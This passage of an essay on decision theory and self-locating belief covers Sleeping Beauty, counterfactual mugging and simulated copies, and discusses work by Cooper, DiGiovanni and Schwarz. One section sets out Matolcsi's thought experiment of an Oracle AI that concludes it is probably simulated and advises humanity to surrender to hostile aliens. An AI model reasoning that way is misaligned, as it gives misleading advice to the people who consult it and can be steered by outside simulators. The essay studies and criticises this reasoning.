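
and so cooperates both times with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Dorothea's average payoff is 2.1 + 0.8p, so she should always try to cooperate. But a square root like this isn't a polynomial.

Theodora could approximate it, though, by sampling Dorothea's choice N times and treating the results as if they were Dorothea's policy. For example, if three of four samples cooperated, she would use F(3/4). As N increases, this method gets as close as one likes to any continuous dependence function, and the best policies for the approximate problems approach the best policies for the original. With enough samples, cooperating is the only policy that Dorothea would endorse. She then has 2N simulated selves and one real self, so she is almost certain that she is a simulation.

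The approximations have to be sensible. CDT with SIA evaluates only the effects of small changes in policy, so tiny ripples in an approximate F can make it endorse policies that are far from the best. Cooper and colleagues show that carefully chosen ripples could make it endorse almost any policy. The best policy still has an advantage, because endorsed policies approach it however the approximations are constructed.

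Another method uses the fact that only small changes matter. It doesn't try to reproduce F everywhere, just near the policy that the agent expects to follow. Let π be that policy and π′ some other policy, and let the agent move a small fraction ε of the way from π to π′. If F is differentiable, one can find a weight ρ and a rule τ such that

F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ[τ(π′) − F(π)]

When the agent shifts its policy slightly toward π′, the dependant shifts toward a corresponding policy, τ(π′), at a rate ρ relative to the agent's. Under Cooper and colleagues' rule for beliefs, Generalised Generalised Thirding, the agent's credence in being at a position is proportional to the expected number of times the position occurs, multiplied by the weight of the dependant there.

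For the medicated Dorothea, suitable weights are 0.8 for herself and 2 for Theodora. Theodora decides twice, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is

0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6

If she is Theodora, cooperating raises by 0.2 the probability that Theodora cooperates both times. If she is herself, cooperating leaves her 2 worse off. The overall advantage of cooperating is 5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

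Cooper and colleagues prove that, for any differentiable dependence function, CDT with these beliefs endorses a policy exactly when the slope of the ex ante payoff at that policy isn't positive in any direction. The best policy always meets this condition, but a policy at a low point or on a flat stretch can also meet it, because the slope there is zero, as in the earlier cases of self-endorsing bad policies.

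They also describe a method that uses explicit simulations but matches F only near the expected policy. The methods all allow the medicated Dorothea to cooperate, but they disagree about how likely she is to be herself:

| Method | Dependence functions it covers | Dorothea's credence in being herself |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulations | Polynomials without negative coefficients | Does not apply |
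| Approximation with N samples | Continuous | 1/(2N + 1) |
| Simulations matched near one policy | Differentiable | 1/3, using one simulation for each decision |
| Generalised Generalised Thirding | Differentiable | 1/6, using the weights above |

These numbers seem to measure how strongly other people's choices depend on Dorothea's. They are hard to read as competing estimates of a fact about her, since even within one method, different weights give different credences and the same recommendation. The numbers are useful for calculating the best policy but don't give her much reason to believe that she might be someone else.

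### Poisoned wine and shared coins

A discontinuous dependence function can make all of these methods fail. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the Predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. The agent values drinking safe wine at 1, drinking poisoned wine at −100 and not drinking at 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

But an agent that is sure it will never drink knows that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, drinking once would be worth 1. If it is somehow inside the Predictor's forecast, drinking would cause the Predictor to poison the wine, but the agent expects this to do no harm because the real agent won't drink. CDT therefore recommends drinking, so a CDT agent can't endorse the best policy.

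The jump is essential. If the Predictor instead sampled the agent once and poisoned the wine only if the sample drank, a policy of drinking with probability p would be worth p(1 − 101p). The best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, and a CDT agent with SIA beliefs could endorse it. With more samples, the best probability falls toward zero, but it reaches zero only if the Predictor can detect any chance of drinking, however small.

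Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can keep a CDT agent from drinking the wine. They assume that a reasonable theory requires the agent to consider it possible that it is any exact copy that might exist, and to believe that its act there affects what that copy does. They also assume that the agent must give no credence to positions that can't occur under its policy. This second assumption rules out avoiding the wine for fear that it is poisoned, because there is no poisoned wine if the agent's policy is never to drink.

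Doubt can also fail when the Predictor does run an exact copy. In another example, adapted from a problem by Oesterheld and Conitzer, the agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, or take neither. The Predictor runs a copy and puts $3 in the box that the copy doesn't take. If the copy takes neither, the Predictor chooses a box at random.

If the agent and its copy can toss separate coins, the best policy is to choose a box at random, which earns $0.50 on average. If their coins always match, they always choose the same box and the agent loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects its copy to take neither box thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3. If it is real, it expects to gain $0.50 on average by paying $1 for a box. If it is the copy, it expects the real agent to take nothing, so its own choice makes no difference. It therefore takes a box as long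 as it thinks there is any chance it is real.

### What happens when inputs differ

None of this yet settles what to do about a false input. Cooper and colleagues' main model has no observations, so it doesn't distinguish a copy that sees the truth from one that sees a lie. They left observations out partly because of the problem with the shoes, where an agent may need to identify with someone whose input differs from its own. A Predictor might also simulate an agent several times with different inputs in what the model treats as a single position.

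An appendix adds inputs back in, so a policy now gives the probability of each act on each input. A dependant may respond to any part of the policy. When the agent receives an input, it works out its beliefs by considering small changes in its response to that input alone. If the dependence functions change smoothly with each response, the agent can again endorse the best policy.

Taylor's theorem extends to counterfactual mugging with a Predictor that runs no copy. Suppose the probability that the Predictor pays out after heads equals the probability that the agent would pay on hearing "tails". The Predictor's decision after heads and the agent's decision after tails each happen 0.5 times in expectation, and they can have the same weight. An agent that hears "tails" therefore assigns each a credence of one half and pays, just as it would if the Predictor ran a copy.

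The method even gives the right answer for the mugging that fools nobody, in which the agent pays only after calculating that a distant digit of pi is odd. But to get that answer, the agent would have to give a credence of one half to being part of the Predictor's estimate in a world where the digit is even, and it couldn't honestly believe that after its calculation.

The extension still doesn't help an agent coordinate its responses to different inputs, because it changes one response at a time and holds the others fixed.

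### An oracle outnumbered by simulations

A doubting agent's choice can depend on how many copies there are, so anyone who can run copies may be able to influence that choice. Elga's "brain race" was an early example. Matolcsi gives a more elaborate one, which generalises an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction.

In Matolcsi's story, humanity has a superintelligent AI, the Oracle, which always tries to predict honestly what people will observe. Hostile aliens demand some territory. People ask the Oracle how likely the President is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war and the President would be pleased.

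But the Oracle considers how easily another civilization could simulate an Oracle at the moment of an important decision. The simulators would need to create only the Oracle and what it observes, not a whole world. Such simulations could greatly outnumber real decisions. The Oracle also guesses that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so they would make the simulated President approve of giving in. It concludes that it is probably in one of these simulations and advises people to give in.

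With a few invented numbers, one can see how little it takes. Suppose the real President would approve with probability 0.9 after a war and 0.2 after giving in. There are also N simulations, in which the President always approves of giving in and never approves of war. If the Oracle treats each run as equally likely to be its own, its predictions are

P(approve | war) = 0.9 / (N + 1)

P(approve | give in) = (N + 0.2) / (N + 1)

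A single simulation is enough to reverse its advice, by lowering the first probability to 45% and raising the second to 60%.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities. The real decision could determine who controls a large part of the universe, whereas a decision in a simulation that uses few resources affects only what the simulators have provided. People should therefore weight each possibility by how much depends on it. In the numerical example, if there are N simulations and each simulated decision matters s times as much as the real one, going to war is better as long as Ns is below 0.7. A million simulations would change the answer only if each mattered at least seven ten-millionths as much as reality.

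Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation of someone writing about simulations, and that he'll see a thank-you message in the sky when he finishes. But he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because if he won, the simulation would be about to end and the money would be useless. So he acts almost entirely as if he were in the real world.

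Weighting by stakes also explains why copies in the earlier problems should influence an agent while the Oracle's simulations shouldn't. A copy in counterfactual mugging may determine whether a real person gets $10,000. The simulated Oracle determines nothing of comparable importance. But its goal is to predict its own observations accurately, and simulated observations count as much as real ones toward that goal, much as simulated money counts for a copy that wants it. One of Matolcsi's readers proposed changing the goal to giving accurate answers only to the Oracle's makers in the real world, so that its accuracy in a simulation wouldn't matter to it.

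Giving the Oracle the same beliefs as the people who consult it would help less. In the story, a farmer whose land goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence the Oracle. The Oracle replies that, apart from the one sentence it has heard, the farmer doesn't exist. Matolcsi imagines an Oracle that assumes everyone else is as real as it is. Simulators could still manipulate this Oracle, because simulating everyone on Earth would take few resources compared with those they would gain by controlling a universe.

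Some readers objected that the Oracle can't know what its simulators want, since for every simulator that would reward one answer, another might reward the opposite. These simulators might include humans who had won the war and were running simulations to protect their past. Matolcsi answered that nearly all simulators would at least want people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and does it. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that the Oracle knows nothing about its simulators' wishes, but it doesn't show that an Oracle could learn enough to favor the aliens in a particular dispute.

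Others doubted that any trained AI would reason like this, since such an AI would be too easy to manipulate and developers would train the habit out. Matolcsi agreed that training won't produce such Oracles and described the story as mostly a fun thought experiment. Another reader doubted that this sort of reasoning applied to anything, but later replied with a link to a post about having changed their mind.

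One reader raised the more basic objection that expected values also require probabilities, so the agent still has to decide how much weight to give each possible world. Matolcsi answered that even if there is an objective prior over worlds, simulators can easily change the probability of being in a particular place, but can't manipulate expected values as easily. In his view, the agent can ignore a small simulation, while a large one, or an offer of something valuable outside the simulation, is a fair deal and not a trick.

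How far simulators can shift an agent's beliefs also depends on its rule for self-locating belief. Suppose an agent gives a prior probability of 1% to a world where simulators run a million copies of it, and 99% to a world with no copies. With SIA, its credence in being a copy is about 99.99%. A halfer's credence in being a copy is at most 1%, because a halfer leaves the probability of the first world at 1%. SIA is the rule that makes CDT compatible with the best policy, but it also makes an agent's beliefs very sensitive to anyone who might run many copies. Weighting by stakes is therefore more important for a thirder than for a halfer.

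### Updating and accepting the loss

The remedies so far try to make an updating agent choose the policy that looked best before it updated. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* questions whether the agent must do this. The paper defends EDT with SIA, or with SSA and the widest reference class, even though Briggs showed that a thirder who follows EDT can end up with a guaranteed loss of money.

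In Briggs's example, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins slightly more than $15 if the coin lands heads and loses slightly less than $15 if it lands tails. At each waking, she can take another bet that loses slightly less than $20 after heads and wins slightly more than $5 after tails. A thirder who follows EDT gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to bet at both wakings. The second bet therefore seems worth slightly more than

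2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0

and she accepts it. If she accepts everything, she loses almost $5 however the coin lands.

DiGiovanni replies that, to avoid this, Beauty would commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet if she could. If she can't commit and wakes up free to choose, she should take the second bet as well, because she now has good reason to think the coin landed tails. The combined loss from the two bets doesn't show that the second choice was wrong when she made it. He compares this to saying that an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging if it can commit in advance, but not if it is "born into" the problem.

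One might object that this is inconsistent, since Beauty has beliefs on waking that she would have wanted to ignore. DiGiovanni answers that under EDT an agent should choose the best available act. A commitment makes some acts unavailable, so an agent that keeps its commitment isn't going against its beliefs. He sees no reason for an agent that hasn't committed itself to choose as if it were still in the past, and says the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

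He also considers an example by Christiano, in which a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true. The agent had previously thought the statement as likely as not. Christiano thinks it should now bet as if the probability were 99%, and that betting as if it were 99.9% would be a serious mistake. But if a hundred copies of the agent each consult a calculator, SIA gives odds of 99 to 1 that the statement is true, because 99 copies would see this answer if it were true and one if it were false. Under EDT, the agent then weighs the winnings of 99 copies against the losses of one, so it will accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

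Christiano calls this double counting. DiGiovanni sees nothing wrong with including both factors, because he thinks one concerns which world is actual and the other concerns how much the agent's choice influences in that world. But if an agent cares about all the copies equally, it will predictably do worse by including both factors than by using only one. It would also be easier for simulators to influence, since additional copies in a possible world would affect its calculation twice.

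DiGiovanni's best argument is that the betting arguments make beliefs depend on decision theory and values. If Beauty should be a thirder under CDT and a halfer under EDT, someone unsure which theory is right would have to adjust their opinion about a coin to fit their opinion about rational choice. They might have to adjust it again if they became more selfish, because the betting arguments assume that the agent cares about all its copies. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject where beliefs should depend on values in this way. He would rather form beliefs for independent reasons and accept that they sometimes lead to a loss.

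That position is consistent, and it explains why losing money doesn't by itself prove that an agent's beliefs are wrong. But an agent that expects to meet Predictors has a reason to commit now to a policy for problems it hasn't yet encountered, and DiGiovanni agrees that it should. He disagrees with defenders of updateless choice about an agent that never had the chance to commit.

### How seriously to take the doubt

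Schwarz would also have the agent act on what it sees, but he has a different view of self-locating beliefs. In a series of blog posts, he argues that the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem depends on whether a rational person's beliefs have to fit with their earlier beliefs. If they do, he thinks halfing is the most plausible answer, and if they don't, thirding follows. He defends halfing, treating Beauty's memory loss as a case in which her Sunday beliefs have two successors, one on Monday and one on Tuesday.

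In the argument over blackmail, Schwarz was sure that he was real. He is more cautious in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026), where he says he is "moderately confident" that he isn't in a simulation. He argues that simulations are less probable than ordinary worlds before one considers any evidence, and that his evidence is more likely in an ordinary world, so he is very unlikely to be in a simulation. This argument starts from the probability of each kind of world, so simulators can't defeat it just by running more copies, unless the agent accepts SIA.

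Moderate confidence isn't enough to justify taking both boxes, though. Suppose someone thinks a simulation is ten times less likely than an ordinary world to begin with, and that their evidence is half as likely in a simulation. The odds are then 20 to 1 that they are real, which leaves a probability of about 4.8% that they aren't. If the only simulation they might be in is the Predictor's, and they care about the real person's money, one-boxing is still better by

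1/21 × 1,000,000 − 20/21 × 1,000 ≈ $46,667

In counterfactual mugging, paying is better whenever the agent's credence that it is the copy is above 1/101. Schwarz's argument makes the doubt irrelevant only if it lowers that credence below thresholds like this one.

It would also have to apply to someone who already knows that the Predictor runs a copy. This person can't rely on the general improbability of simulations, because they know that one exists and have to work out whether they are in it. Looking around may not help either. In another 2026 post, *Integrating centred information*, Schwarz describes seeing a red wall about a meter away. He can tell by sight that the wall is there, but not who he is or what time it is, because retinal cells respond to light in the same way wherever and whenever it reaches them.
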